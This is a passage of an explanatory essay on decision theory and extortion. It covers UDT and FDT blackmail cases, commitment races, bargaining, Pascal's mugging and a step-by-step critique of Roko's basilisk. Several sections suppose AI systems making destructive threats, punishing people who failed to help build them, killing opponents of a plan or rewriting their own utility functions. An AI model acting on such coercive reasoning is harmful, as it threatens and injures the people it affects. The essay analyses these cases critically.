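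Demski defends the FDT answer by comparing the person in front of the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost, which doesn't show that the bet was a mistake. Demski thinks a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge a policy by how it does across everything that could have happened. MacAskill objects that old beliefs are a poor guide. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since found that you prefer hummus, you should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees, but says that UDT gives the same answer, because the policy that looked best beforehand was to find out which you preferred and choose that.

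Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, thinks a version of Bomb succeeds as an objection to it, at least for human beings. In this version, the simulation also saw a bomb, so you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you are, the simulation will end as soon as you choose, and a selfish person needn't care what happens next. If you are real, taking the left box will kill you. A selfish person therefore takes the right box. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because a UDT agent values whole histories of the world, and nothing in them marks which person is "me". Dai doesn't consider this a fault in a theory for AI systems, since we don't need to build them with such selfish values.

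Selfishness also matters when a simulated owner reads the arsonist's demand. If she cares only about herself and the simulation will then end, her choice affects her only if she is real. She therefore pays, which leads the arsonist to threaten the real owner.

Demski also describes the dispute in game-theoretic terms. UDT agents choose the best strategy for the whole game, while CDT agents also require each later move to be best once they reach it. This requirement, called subgame perfection, earlier gave the owner a reason to doubt that the arsonist would light a fire. If both of them accept it, he won't punish a refusal, and she can safely refuse. If she drops it to resist threats that are already real, she can't consistently call him irrational for dropping it too. He may then burn down the restaurant because both of them stick to their policies.

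## What happens when both sides commit

In *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong describes a model of blackmail that he attributes to Yudkowsky. Baron Chastity has had an affair with the Countess of Rectitude and wants her to pay him to keep quiet. Each would lose 100 units of utility if the affair were exposed, and the payment would transfer 10 units from her to him. The Baron chooses one of four policies, and the Countess then chooses her best response to it.

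| Baron's policy | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply | Result (Baron, Countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Keeps quiet | Tells | Pay | +10, −10 |
| Never tell | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Always tell | Tells | Tells | Refuse | −100, −100 |
| Tell only if paid | Tells | Keeps quiet | Refuse | 0, 0 |

The Baron assumes that the Countess will correctly foresee any policy he picks, so he picks blackmail. This assumption also lets him avoid the regress of simulations. Since she pays, he never has to tell anyone. He could also threaten to burn down his own palace if she refuses, without making himself worse off.

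Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The Countess treats the Baron's policy as fixed, and he knows that she does. Omega has the same advantage over the person choosing boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Now suppose instead that the Countess commits to refusing all blackmail, and the Baron treats that as a fixed fact. Blackmail would leave him 100 worse off and silence would leave him no worse off, so he keeps quiet. Each of them therefore does best when the other takes their commitment as given.

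The blackmailer and his target can't both be right that the other is adjusting to their policy, because each would be treating the other's policy as fixed while expecting the other to adjust. Armstrong warns that the full argument is trickier. But both can believe that the other is adjusting. If he commits to blackmail and she commits to refusing, he tells everyone and they each lose 100.

The Countess could ask her brother, the Archduke, to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her or reveals the affair. This deters the Baron if he treats the Archduke's policy as fixed. If the Baron has already committed himself and expects the Archduke to back down, they have the same problem.

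### What it means to commit first

One commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* proposed that whoever commits first wins, so once the Baron has committed, the Countess gains nothing by committing to refuse. Another objected that an agent never commits at a particular moment, because its source code already determines what it will do. A third argued that the outcome depends on whether one side learns of the other's commitment before making its own.

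This needn't match the order in which events happen. Years before the man comes to town, the restaurant owner decides whether to save money. If she works out what he will demand and saves money to pay him, she is responding to his commitment, although he hasn't made it yet. If he reads in her old diary that she never pays extortionists and leaves her alone, he is responding to hers. People who discuss such cases say one commitment comes before another in "logical time" if the second depends on working out the first.

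In logical time, the two sides have no shared clock. Each learns about the other at its own pace and may commit at any stage. If the Baron commits before he has thought about what the Countess will do, and she commits before she has thought about him, each has committed first by their own reckoning.

Committing first also helps only if the other side can tell. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that the first mover's advantage disappears if the second mover's observation is even slightly noisy. Suppose the Countess is certain that the Baron won't commit to blackmail, then sees a faint sign that he has. She assumes the sign is an error and refuses. The Baron can foresee this, so he has no reason to commit. The reasoning depends on her initial certainty, since she might take the sign seriously if she had some doubt.

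This matters for acausal threats, because an agent that has to infer a commitment will usually have worse information than one that observes it.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what can happen when agents can learn of each other's commitments. His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. It runs as follows:

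1. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if that is the cheapest option, even if the threatener created the situation on purpose.
2. It also makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in without retaliating.
3. It therefore gains if others learn of its commitments before they make their own.
4. If it thinks about the others first, it may discover their commitments and find that its best option is to give in. This gives it a reason to commit before it has thought much.
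5. If two agents commit in ignorance of each other, their commitments may be incompatible, and both may then carry them out.

Suppose the arsonist finds a second extortionist working his street. The restaurants there pay $1,000 a month in total, which the two men have to divide. Each can commit to fighting unless he gets $900, or stay flexible. Two flexible men split the money evenly, but a flexible man accepts $100 if the other has committed. A fight costs each of them $2,000.

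| | Second man commits | Second man stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| First man commits | −$2,000, −$2,000 | +$900, +$100 |
| First man stays flexible | +$100, +$900 | +$500, +$500 |

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. It has two equilibria in which one man commits and the other gives way. The men are in identical positions, so the payoffs don't determine which of them gets the $900. (In a third equilibrium, each commits with a probability of 16%, and they fight about 2.6% of the time.)

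What each man does depends on how likely he thinks the other is to commit. If r is that probability, committing is better when:

900(1 − r) − 2,000r > 500(1 − r) + 100r

Committing has the higher expected payoff when r is below 16%. If both men put r at 10%, each expects $610 from committing and $460 from staying flexible, so both commit and lose $2,000 each. If both put r at 20%, they stay flexible and get $500 each. If one puts it at 10% and the other at 20%, the first man commits and gets $900.

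Now suppose the second man can find out whether the first has committed. He can always avoid a fight by giving way if the first man has committed. But if the first man knows this, he will commit and leave the second man with $100. The second man would have been better off if he couldn't find out, or if the first man had thought he couldn't. When agents can work out each other's policies by reasoning, thinking about the other side carries the same risk, so an agent might rush to commit before it has thought about the other side.

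In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each think briefly about game theory and commit to punishing bullies. They later meet and find they define bullying differently. One thinks nobody should demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

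Suppose they have $100 to divide and the first system can't use more than $50. The Nash solution gives each $50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about $33 to the first and $67 to the second. If each insists on its share under the rule it prefers, their demands total about $117 and they end up in conflict, although neither was trying to exploit the other.

An obvious objection is that intelligent agents wouldn't make such foolish commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they have to commit early to gain the advantage, so they may do it before they are wise enough to see the danger. Another objection is that people rarely carry out brutal threats or fight destructive wars over them. He answers that AI systems could commit themselves more easily and credibly than people, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler,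 used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks us to imagine that she could have made any threat credible.

He doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. The argument also applies less to agents who care about how a threat came about. If enough agents refuse to give way, committing to exploit them stops being profitable, as it does for the two extortionists when r rises above 16%.

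### Whether updateless agents avoid the race

An updateless agent seems to have no need to race to commit first, since it can refuse threats without having bound itself beforehand. One commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* called this "free precommitment". If the Baron is considering blackmail and reads in the Countess's source code that she would refuse, he does not threaten her.

This works if the Baron adjusts his policy to hers. But he may be updateless too, and may have decided that barons do best by blackmailing everyone and letting the countesses adjust.

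DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that following a particular decision theory doesn't determine what the other side will do. He considers a policy of demanding a fair share and rejecting unfair offers. For this to prevent conflict in general, he thinks one of two assumptions has to hold:

- nearly all capable agents reason so similarly that when one adopts the policy, the others do too
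- the other side chooses whatever policy is best given yours

DiGiovanni finds neither assumption plausible. Two agents can share a decision theory but model the problem differently or pay attention to different evidence. They may also have learned to bargain with different kinds of opponents, so different methods have worked for them. As for the second assumption, an agent that refuses to adjust to others, for fear of exploitation, can't be very confident that they will adjust to it.

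He concludes that two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Their actions depend on their priors, the probabilities they assigned before learning about each other.

The Baron and the Countess can collide this way without either making a mistake. Suppose he starts out believing that 95% of countesses would pay, but he can't tell which. If he blackmails all of them, he gains 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, so he adopts that policy. She starts out believing that 5% of barons blackmail everyone, while the rest blackmail only countesses who would pay. She loses 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average if her policy is to refuse and 10 if it is to pay, so she refuses.

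When these two meet, he blackmails her, she refuses, and they each lose 100. Both may have had accurate priors. If 5% of barons blackmail everyone and 5% of countesses refuse, one meeting in 400 ends this way, and each side may consider the risk worthwhile.

An updateless agent doesn't have to avoid information, because it can learn whatever it likes and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. But the earlier self still has to choose which discoveries the agent should respond to. If the second extortionist gives way whenever he discovers a commitment, he avoids fights but encourages the first extortionist to commit. If he never gives way, he discourages commitments but fights anyone who has already made one. The better policy depends on how many opponents he expects to deter and how many he expects to have committed already, which he has to judge from his prior.

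In the comments on DiGiovanni's post, a reader suggested that an agent might avoid conflict by reading the other agent's source code and seeing that it would reject a high demand. DiGiovanni replied that the same argument works in reverse, because an agent that has committed to a high demand can hope that the other side reads its code and asks for less.

The reader also asked why people shouldn't leave the problem to AI systems, which ought to be better at solving it. DiGiovanni agreed that some of it can wait, but worried that early systems might commit themselves before they were good at this sort of reasoning, or that people might build bad commitments into them. More capable agents may get better at taking advantage of each other as well as at cooperating.

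*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, originally argued that a superintelligent AI could easily resist the other side's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, but still made the much weaker claim that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

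DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. But he disagrees with people who think decision theory guarantees this. The Countess's refusal guarantees that nobody gets money out of her by blackmail, but someone could still hurt her.

### Conditional commitments

The two extortionists could avoid a fight if each made his commitment depend on the other's. They could settle on $500 each by using programs like Tennenholtz's, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

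But they could also submit copies of a program that gives the first man $900 and the second $100, and fights anyone who submits something else. The second man would still have no reason to switch, since $100 is better than losing $2,000. If the first man submits this program and the second submits the one that splits the money evenly, they fight.

DiGiovanni therefore distinguishes bargaining from problems like the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would agree to cooperate if they could trust each other, and conditional commitments provide that trust. In bargaining, the two sides disagree about which outcome to aim for. Conditional commitments can enforce an agreement, but both sides still have to choose the same one. They also have to be able to read each other's commitments and check that those commitments control what each side does.

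A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* suggested a more elaborate condition for the Countess. She would refuse any baron who would not have blackmailed someone committed to refusing, but pay one who would blackmail her regardless. To stop barons from exploiting this, she would also refuse anyone who had deliberately made himself the second kind. This policy avoids some collisions, but she has to know how each baron came to be the way he is, so a baron who could hide that he had changed himself would get paid.

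### Disclosing private information

Two sides can also end up fighting because one knows something the other doesn't. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries disputing territory. The first country offers a split, and they go to war if the second rejects it. The first doesn't know whether the second's army is strong or weak.

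Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by going to war, whoever wins. The second country would win with probability 80% if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. A war is then worth 70 to a strong country and 20 to a weak one, so the first country has to offer at least that much to avoid fighting. If it offers 70, it keeps 30 for certain. If it offers 20, a weak country accepts and the first country keeps 80, but a strong country fights and the first country gets 10 on average.

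If the first country thinks there is a 20% chance that the second is strong, offering 20 brings it 66 on average, so it makes the low offer. When the second country is strong, they fight, although both would have preferred a 25-75 split.

The strong country could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack. The strong country may therefore prefer war to inspection. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a commitment that covers disclosure as well as action. The strong country reveals its strength only if the first country has committed itself to offering an agreed split and leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, the strong country keeps its strength secret and punishes the first country.

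Commitments of this kind can provably sustain any feasible outcome in which each side gets at least what it could expect if the others punished it without revealing their private information. This includes every outcome that meets that minimum and that neither side could improve on without making the other worse off.

They also give a version for computer programs, based on Oesterheld's program that sometimes cooperates without simulating its opponent. An opponent that cheats can gain a little when this happens. If the program has a 1% chance of skipping the simulation, their formula limits the gain to about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

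The method assumes the two sides can make binding commitments, examine each other's commitments and prove that what they disclose is true. The program version also needs a shared source of random numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that today's institutions and AI systems are not transparent enough for this. A system that shows its source code might also reveal its secrets, so they suggest that copies of the two systems could inspect each other inside a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything.

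The countries also have to agree on which split to commit to, so the bargaining problem remains. This remedy does little against a purely acausal threat, because neither side can send inspectors.

### Revising a commitment

An agent that commits early may not have thought of every possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider what the agent should do when it later thinks of one that would have changed its mind.

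In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first but knows in advance how she will respond. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she drives on, −1 if she swerves and the predictor drives on, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor will swerve if it foresees that Alice would drive on regardless, so she adopts a policy of always driving on. She hasn't considered that she might face a "crazy" predictor that drives on whatever she does.

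Alice then sees the predictor driving towards her, and the possibility of a crazy predictor occurs to her. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her original policy and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability p she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start. Driving on would have brought her −10p on average and swerving would have brought her −1, so she swerves if p is above 10%.

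This is still updateless reasoning. Alice works out the prior she should have had with the new possibility included, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. She doesn't treat the fact that the predictor is driving towards her as a reason to raise p.

However, a normal predictor can exploit her open-mindedness. If it foresees that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, it can drive on to make her think of them. She then loses 1 to a predictor that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

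Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and also avoid this sort of exploitation. They describe a second kind of agent, which revises its policy only when this wouldn't make it exploitable. But that agent would crash into a crazy predictor here, so they prefer the agent that follows its revised prior, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

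Their proposal assumes that Alice has a sound method for deciding what her earlier prior should have been, but they don't specify that method. They also allow that she might later choose to become closed-minded, for example because other agents would find a fixed policy easier to predict.

The restaurant owner could face a similar choice. Suppose she has resolved to refuse all extortion because she expects threateners to leave refusers alone, and she then thinks of an arsonist who punishes refusers regardless. If she is open-minded, she has to ask what probability she should have given such an arsonist before she made her resolution. A responsive arsonist would gain if the idea frightened her into paying. He can't give her the idea without sending her a message, but a neighbour might give it to her by accident by describing an arsonist who punishes refusers regardless.

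## Roko's basilisk examined step by step

In July 2010, a user called Roko published a post on LessWrong about a superintelligent, well-meaning future AI. Once it existed, the AI would punish people who had known that humanity was in danger of extinction but had not given all their disposable income to reducing the danger. People who foresaw this would give more, which would make a good outcome more likely. The argument is called a basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because reading the argument would supposedly expose a person to the punishment.

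LessWrong's wiki page, *Roko's basilisk*, reconstructs the reasoning. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, had proposed that an advanced AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the goals people would have after further moral progress. He had also devised timeless decision theory, which resembles FDT. Roko combined the two ideas to argue that an AI seeking the best for humanity would aim to exist as soon as possible, and that if it reasoned acausally, it might threaten people who could speed up its creation. Roko thought this would be unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

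Roko meant the argument as an objection to building such an AI, though popular accounts often present it as a plea for donations to AI research. When a commenter pointed out that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to Yudkowsky's institute than to raise money for it, Roko answered that he sided with the mob.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied angrily, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He argued that a distant AI has a motive to carry out blackmail only if its targets think about it in enough detail, so people should avoid doing that. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try would know enough to do it, and wasn't sure that he did either. He then deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic for about five years.

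Because of the ban, outsiders had to guess what LessWrong's users thought. A few months later, an anonymous editor of RationalWiki, a site that criticises pseudoscience, wrote that the users did believe the idea. RationalWiki remained the main source on the incident for several years, since nobody could discuss it on LessWrong. In 2014, the magazine Slate ran an article titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

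Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's version might be right, but had feared that somebody could repair one of its many variants. He saw no reason to leave the post up, since readers had nothing to gain from any version. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as giving a probability of about zero that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it, and as calling the removal of the post "a huge mistake". These statements are broadly consistent with his 2010 comment, though he warned there that Roko had potentially given superintelligences an increased motive to do evil.

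### Reports of distress

The evidence of distress from 2010 is thin. Roko wrote that one person at Yudkowsky's institute, who wished to remain anonymous, had worried "to the point of having terrible nightmares". *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes a larger claim from Slate that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. According to the wiki page, outlets that describe the forum's users as believers cite no evidence except the ban. Gwern, a LessWrong user, reported that only a few people there seemed to take the basilisk very seriously.

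In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), one of the forum's moderators writes that a new user worried about the basilisk or something like it turns up about once a month. Nobody knows how many others worry in private or read the argument calmly. The moderator also knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously without fearing extortion.

Explanations seldom help the worried users, who tend to reply with an edge case the explanation didn't cover. The moderator suspects an "anxiety loop", in which thinking about the threat makes the fear worse, and recommends sleep, exercise, friends and perhaps a therapist over further study. That advice is a guess, since the moderator had never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. One commenter had been thinking about such threats for about ten months.

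The fear doesn't always push people towards building AI. The blogger Ziz LaSota wrote that she came to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world, which is nearly the reverse of what Roko's AI demands.

### The argument in five premises

Without the details of Roko's post, the argument needs five things to be true:

1. A superintelligent AI will one day exist.
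2. It will prefer to have existed sooner.
3. It will have a policy of punishing people who knew about it and didn't help.
4. It will be able to find out who those people were, and to harm them.
5. Those people will have predicted it well enough for its policy to affect what they did.

**Existence.** One commenter on the wiki page wrote that the basilisk can't exist unless humans cooperate to create it. If so, the AI isn't inevitable, because people could refuse to build it. But a frightened individual can't decide for everybody, so she still has to ask how likely other people are to build a superintelligence that punishes people, since one that never does is no threat to her. Yudkowsky said that if he had expected some design to torture people, he would have built a different AI.

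**A preference for existing sooner.** Roko's AI wants to exist sooner so that it can save more lives. Roughly 60 million people die each year, or about 114 a minute, so an AI that could prevent all these deaths would have a strong reason to regret even a short delay. Yudkowsky replies that an AI with humanity's values would reject torture and blackmail, because people do. Caring more about people would strengthen the AI's reason to arrive early, but also its reason not to torture anyone.

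An AI that didn't care about people would lose little by torturing them, but it would need a reason other than concern for people to want to have existed sooner. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might have such a reason, since it could have started making them earlier, but an AI whose goals concerned only what happened after it was switched on would not.

*Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* (2020) objects that the choice of this AI is arbitrary, since we could equally imagine one that tortures the families of people who didn't help, or one that punishes everybody in inverse proportion to their efforts. But all of these AIs demand help from the target, so the alternatives add to her reasons for helping. Only an AI that punished helpers would weaken those reasons, as the arsonist's rival did for the restaurant owner.

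**A policy of punishment.** Once the AI exists, punishing people can't make it exist any sooner, so it has a reason to punish only if it judges its policy as a whole. Yudkowsky adds that even an AI that could influence people through an exotic decision theory would rather have them believe the threat and then not carry it out. The target can rule out such a bluff only if she can predict what the AI will actually do.

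Another commenter on the wiki page tried to remove the problem of timing. Suppose the AI already exists and wants to put everyone in self-driving cars, which would halve the 1.25 million deaths on the roads each year. If it killed 100,000 people a year for opposing the plan, it would still save more than 500,000 lives. But this AI kills people because they obstruct its plan, so the example gives it no reason to harm someone who merely failed to help build it years ago.

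**Finding and harming the right people.** Old records might show who had posted about the argument or given money, but someone who read about it and told nobody would be harder to find. If the AI guessed, it would sometimes punish people who had never heard of it and sometimes people who had helped, which would weaken the incentive to help. Roko expected it to target people who had thought about the argument, because they had a better chance of modelling the AI. People would then be safest if they had never heard of the AI, which makes the policy poorly suited to recruiting helpers.

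Many of these people would be dead, so the AI would have to recreate them, perhaps as simulations. The forum post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* suggests that you might already be one. Suppose a future agent has filled the universe with simulated people who are wondering whether to create simulations of this kind, and who will suffer if they decide not to. If only one real person in 10,000 ever wonders about this, your wondering is about 10,000 times more likely in a universe full of these simulations than in one without them. A starting probability of one in a million that you live in such a universe would then rise to about 1%.

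This calculation uses Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you had been randomly selected from all observers. The person who posted the calculation began to doubt it in the comments, because on another approach exactly one observer is you whether or not the simulations exist, so you learn nothing from finding yourself here. The calculation also gives no particular support to a punisher, because it would support any other hypothesis that fills the universe with people thinking your exact thoughts, including one in which the simulators reward everyone who refuses.

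### Whether a person can predict the AI well enough

The wiki page explains the role of prediction with an example of two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob doesn't exist yet. If Alice leaves him a large sum of money, he will do things she likes, and if she doesn't, he will do things she dislikes. Alice has his complete source code, so she knows this in advance. If Bob followed CDT, she would see from his code that he would never bother to punish anyone, and she would keep her money. He therefore gains from being an agent who really would punish her.

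A person thinking about a future AI has no code to read, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody on Earth knows enough to be in Alice's position. In reply, a commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asked why the AI would need such a knowledgeable target. The commenter argued that if torturing people made cooperation even slightly more likely, it might be worth the resources, because the AI stands to gain its own existence.

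We can test this reply with two probabilities:

- a, the chance that a person expects punishment if the AI really would punish her
- b, the chance that she expects punishment if it wouldn't

Let N be the number of people who know the argument, and s the share of them who would help if they expected punishment but not otherwise. The policy of punishing then brings the AI this many extra helpers:

N × s × (a − b)

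Suppose 10,000 people know the argument, 10% of them would help out of fear, a is 51% and b is 50%. The AI gets 510 helpers if it has the policy and 500 if it doesn't. These people's predictions are hardly better than a coin toss, but the policy still brings in ten more helpers. If each of the ten makes the AI arrive an hour earlier, it saves about 68,000 lives in total, but it has to punish the 9,490 people who didn't help. Even a benevolent AI would find the policy worthwhile unless it considered each punishment more than seven times as bad as a death. So the commenter is right that a rough prediction could be enough.

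However, a has to be larger than b. If the two are equal, the AI gains nothing by punishing people, just as the arsonist gains nothing from a policy that no owner can detect. The AI can gain from a poor prediction, but only if a different policy would have led to a different prediction.

People form their ideas about future AI from forum posts, films and each other. These would have been the same whatever policy the AI was going to have, which suggests that a equals b.

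A defender of the argument can reply that, although nobody can model the whole of a superintelligent mind, the AI's policy may depend on a short piece of reasoning that people can follow too. A pocket calculator and a supercomputer, for example, give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. Similarly, if the case for punishing is sound, the AI and a careful person will both see that it is. Her expectation would then depend on the same logical fact as the AI's policy, and a would be larger than b.

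This is a better reply than the appeal to rough predictions, but the calculation is much more complex than addition. The AI's answer depends on its values, its decision theory, what it would lose by punishing people, and how many people would help. A person has to guess all of these, and two calculators agree only if they receive the same figures. People who have read Roko's argument also disagree about what the AI would do, and most of those on LessWrong rejected the argument, so they can't all be doing the AI's calculation correctly.

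The reasoning is also circular. The AI gains from punishing people only if their expectations depend on its policy, so a person trying to work out that policy must first decide whether people like her can work it out. She will conclude that the AI won't punish anyone if she assumes they can't, but she may conclude that it will if she assumes they can. The shared reasoning therefore doesn't favour punishment by itself.

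With the figures above, and counting each punishment as no worse than a death, the policy would be worth adopting if a exceeded b by about 0.14 percentage points. Nobody could measure a difference that small, so nobody can rule it out. But Yudkowsky's objection doesn't require proof that the difference is exactly zero. The argument for the basilisk depends on the AI's actual policy affecting what people expect, and the only link its defenders have offered is the shared reasoning, which can favor either punishing or not punishing.

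### Pascal's mugging

A person may accept all this and still worry because even a tiny chance of such a terrible punishment seems too much to her. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued in a similar way that it is rational to live as though God exists, since you might gain heaven and would risk only some time and effort.

Pascal's mugging replaces the infinite reward of Pascal's wager with an enormous but finite harm. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits the idea to Yudkowsky in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2009. Somebody threatens you with an astronomical punishment unless you hand over something small. You are almost certain that he can't carry out the threat, but the harm is so large that the expected loss from refusing is still greater than the value of what he demands. In the paper's example, a man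 tells an AI whose goal is to have more paperclips that he controls an infinite universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives him a tiny amount of resources. A one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth could be enough to make the AI comply.

Suppose a mugger wants $1,000 from you. The more harm he threatens, the less you believe him:

| Threatened harm | Probability you give it | Expected loss if you refuse |
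|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 million | $100 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | $1,000 |
| $1 quadrillion | 1 in 100 billion | $10,000 |

You refuse at a billion dollars but pay at a quadrillion. Each row multiplies the harm by 1,000 but divides the probability by only 100, so the expected loss keeps growing. If your probability always falls more slowly than the harm rises, the mugger can make you pay by naming a large enough figure.

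With Roko's basilisk, the person who imagines the AI decides how long the threatened torture lasts, because there is no mugger to specify it. She can change a year of torture to a million years without having learned anything new about AI.

One response is to limit how bad any outcome can count as when making a decision. If the worst possible outcome counts as a million times worse than losing $1,000, you should refuse the mugger whenever you think the probability is below one in a million, whatever he threatens. Roko's AI asks for much more than $1,000. If losing all your disposable income for life is a thousandth as bad as the worst possible outcome, you should refuse unless the probability is above 0.1%.

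The drawback of this bounded utility is that, near the limit, two million years of torture count as hardly worse than one million. The paper suggests that an AI might change its own utility function so that such threats no longer work on it. People can't easily change what they care about, and someone who adopts a limit only to escape a threat may not really believe in it.

Another response is to discount the claim in proportion to its size. If you divide the probability by at least 1,000 whenever the harm grows 1,000-fold, the expected loss never rises above its starting value. In the table it would never exceed $100, and you would always refuse. This discount is partly justified because a mugger can easily add three zeros to his threat, while agents who could carry out the larger threat are presumably much rarer. But you would then need extraordinary evidence before you took a real danger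 of that size seriously.

A simpler rule is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. This rule fails when many small risks add up. Someone who faced 10,000 separate risks of one in two million would ignore them all, although together they amount to about a 0.5% chance of disaster.

These responses help a person who thinks the basilisk is almost impossible but still feels bound to multiply its tiny probability by an enormous harm. They help much less for someone who gives it a probability of 1%, a figure Roko used for a sceptical reader. That is ten times the 0.1% threshold above, so a limit on utility wouldn't justify refusing. She needs a reason to think the probability is lower, and the strongest is that the AI's policy has no evident way to affect what people expect.

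### When belief makes the threat worthwhile

According to Slate's article, a target who has committed herself to timeless decision theory makes the blackmail more likely by thinking about the AI, because the AI would see that blackmail works on her. People who reject the theory would have nothing to fear.

A responsive threatener prefers targets who give in, but Slate was too quick to assume that people who accept such theories would give in. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the FDT agent would refuse, and the blackmailer sees this and leaves her alone. According to the wiki page, nobody has formally shown that any theory of this family gives in to blackmail. Yudkowsky's claim that, under these theories, rational agents should ignore threats is also too strong, since an FDT agent may do better to pay when the threatener predicts badly or would threaten everyone anyway.

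Readers' belief in the threat isn't enough to make it worthwhile for the AI. If frightened readers help to build the AI, it arrives sooner, but their help would have brought it just as soon if it had no policy of punishing anyone.

*Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* describes a version in which people build the punisher because they are afraid of what it will do to those who didn't build it. This version doesn't rely on prediction by the AI. It resembles a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. Suppose it takes 1,000 engineers to build the AI. If each expects the others to refuse, none of them has a reason to start, and the AI is never built. But they all have a reason to join in if each expects the others to take part, and then the AI is built.

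There is little sign of such a rush. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* thought that nobody had changed their investment in AI because of the basilisk. He had met two people who hoped a future AI would reward them for helping to create it, but they had come to this idea independently of Roko's argument.

The bank run comparison also leaves out how the AI comes to punish people. The engineers decide what to build, and could protect themselves by building an AI that doesn't punish anyone. If they wanted to use the punishment to frighten others into helping, they would have to tell those people about it, which would make it an ordinary threat from living people.

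The engineers might include the punishment because they feared that some later AI would punish them for leaving it out. Another commenter on the same post considered a chain in which each agent punishes because it fears the next one. The universe will eventually run down, so the chain has to end. The last agent would have nobody to fear and no reason to punish the one before it. If each agent could foresee this, none of them, including the first, would have a reason to punish anyone.

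## Policies that make threats fail or do less harm

### Refusing every threat

The owners on the arsonist's street could all sign a public pledge never to pay him. If he is a responsive threatener, he leaves them alone and the pledge does them no harm.

The pledge not to pay doesn't protect restaurant owners from a man who would burn down a refuser's restaurant anyway, perhaps because he committed himself to doing so before he heard of the pledge. A fire costs an owner 1,000 times as much as paying, so signing is worthwhile only if it makes her at least 1,000 times less likely to be threatened.

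Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, warns that a policy which makes threateners worse off also gives them a motive to punish anyone who adopts it. While the owners are still deciding, the arsonist could burn down the restaurant of the first one to sign. The fire would cost him $100, so he would expect to profit if it had more than a one in ten chance of keeping another owner paying. Baumann doesn't consider this decisive and thinks a firm commitment to refuse may still be valuable.

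The owners also have to distinguish threats from hard bargains, and that distinction depends on the default. If an owner refuses every supplier who asks for 10% more, she will lose some whose costs really had risen and whom she would rather have kept.

### Refusing unfair terms some of the time

A gentler policy is to refuse bad terms only some of the time. The standard example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

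A responder who follows CDT accepts $1, since $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who can predict this offers her $1. She could instead commit to rejecting anything below $9. A CDT proposer who foresaw that would offer $9. But a proposer who had already committed to offering $1 would still offer $1, and both would get nothing.

The wiki entry *ultimatum game* reports an informal suggestion by Yudkowsky. The responder decides what split would be fair, say $5 each, and always accepts that or better. She accepts a lower offer with a probability just small enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If he would keep $6, she accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time, because 5/6 of $6 is $5. One set of probabilities that works is:

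| Offer to the responder | Chance she accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

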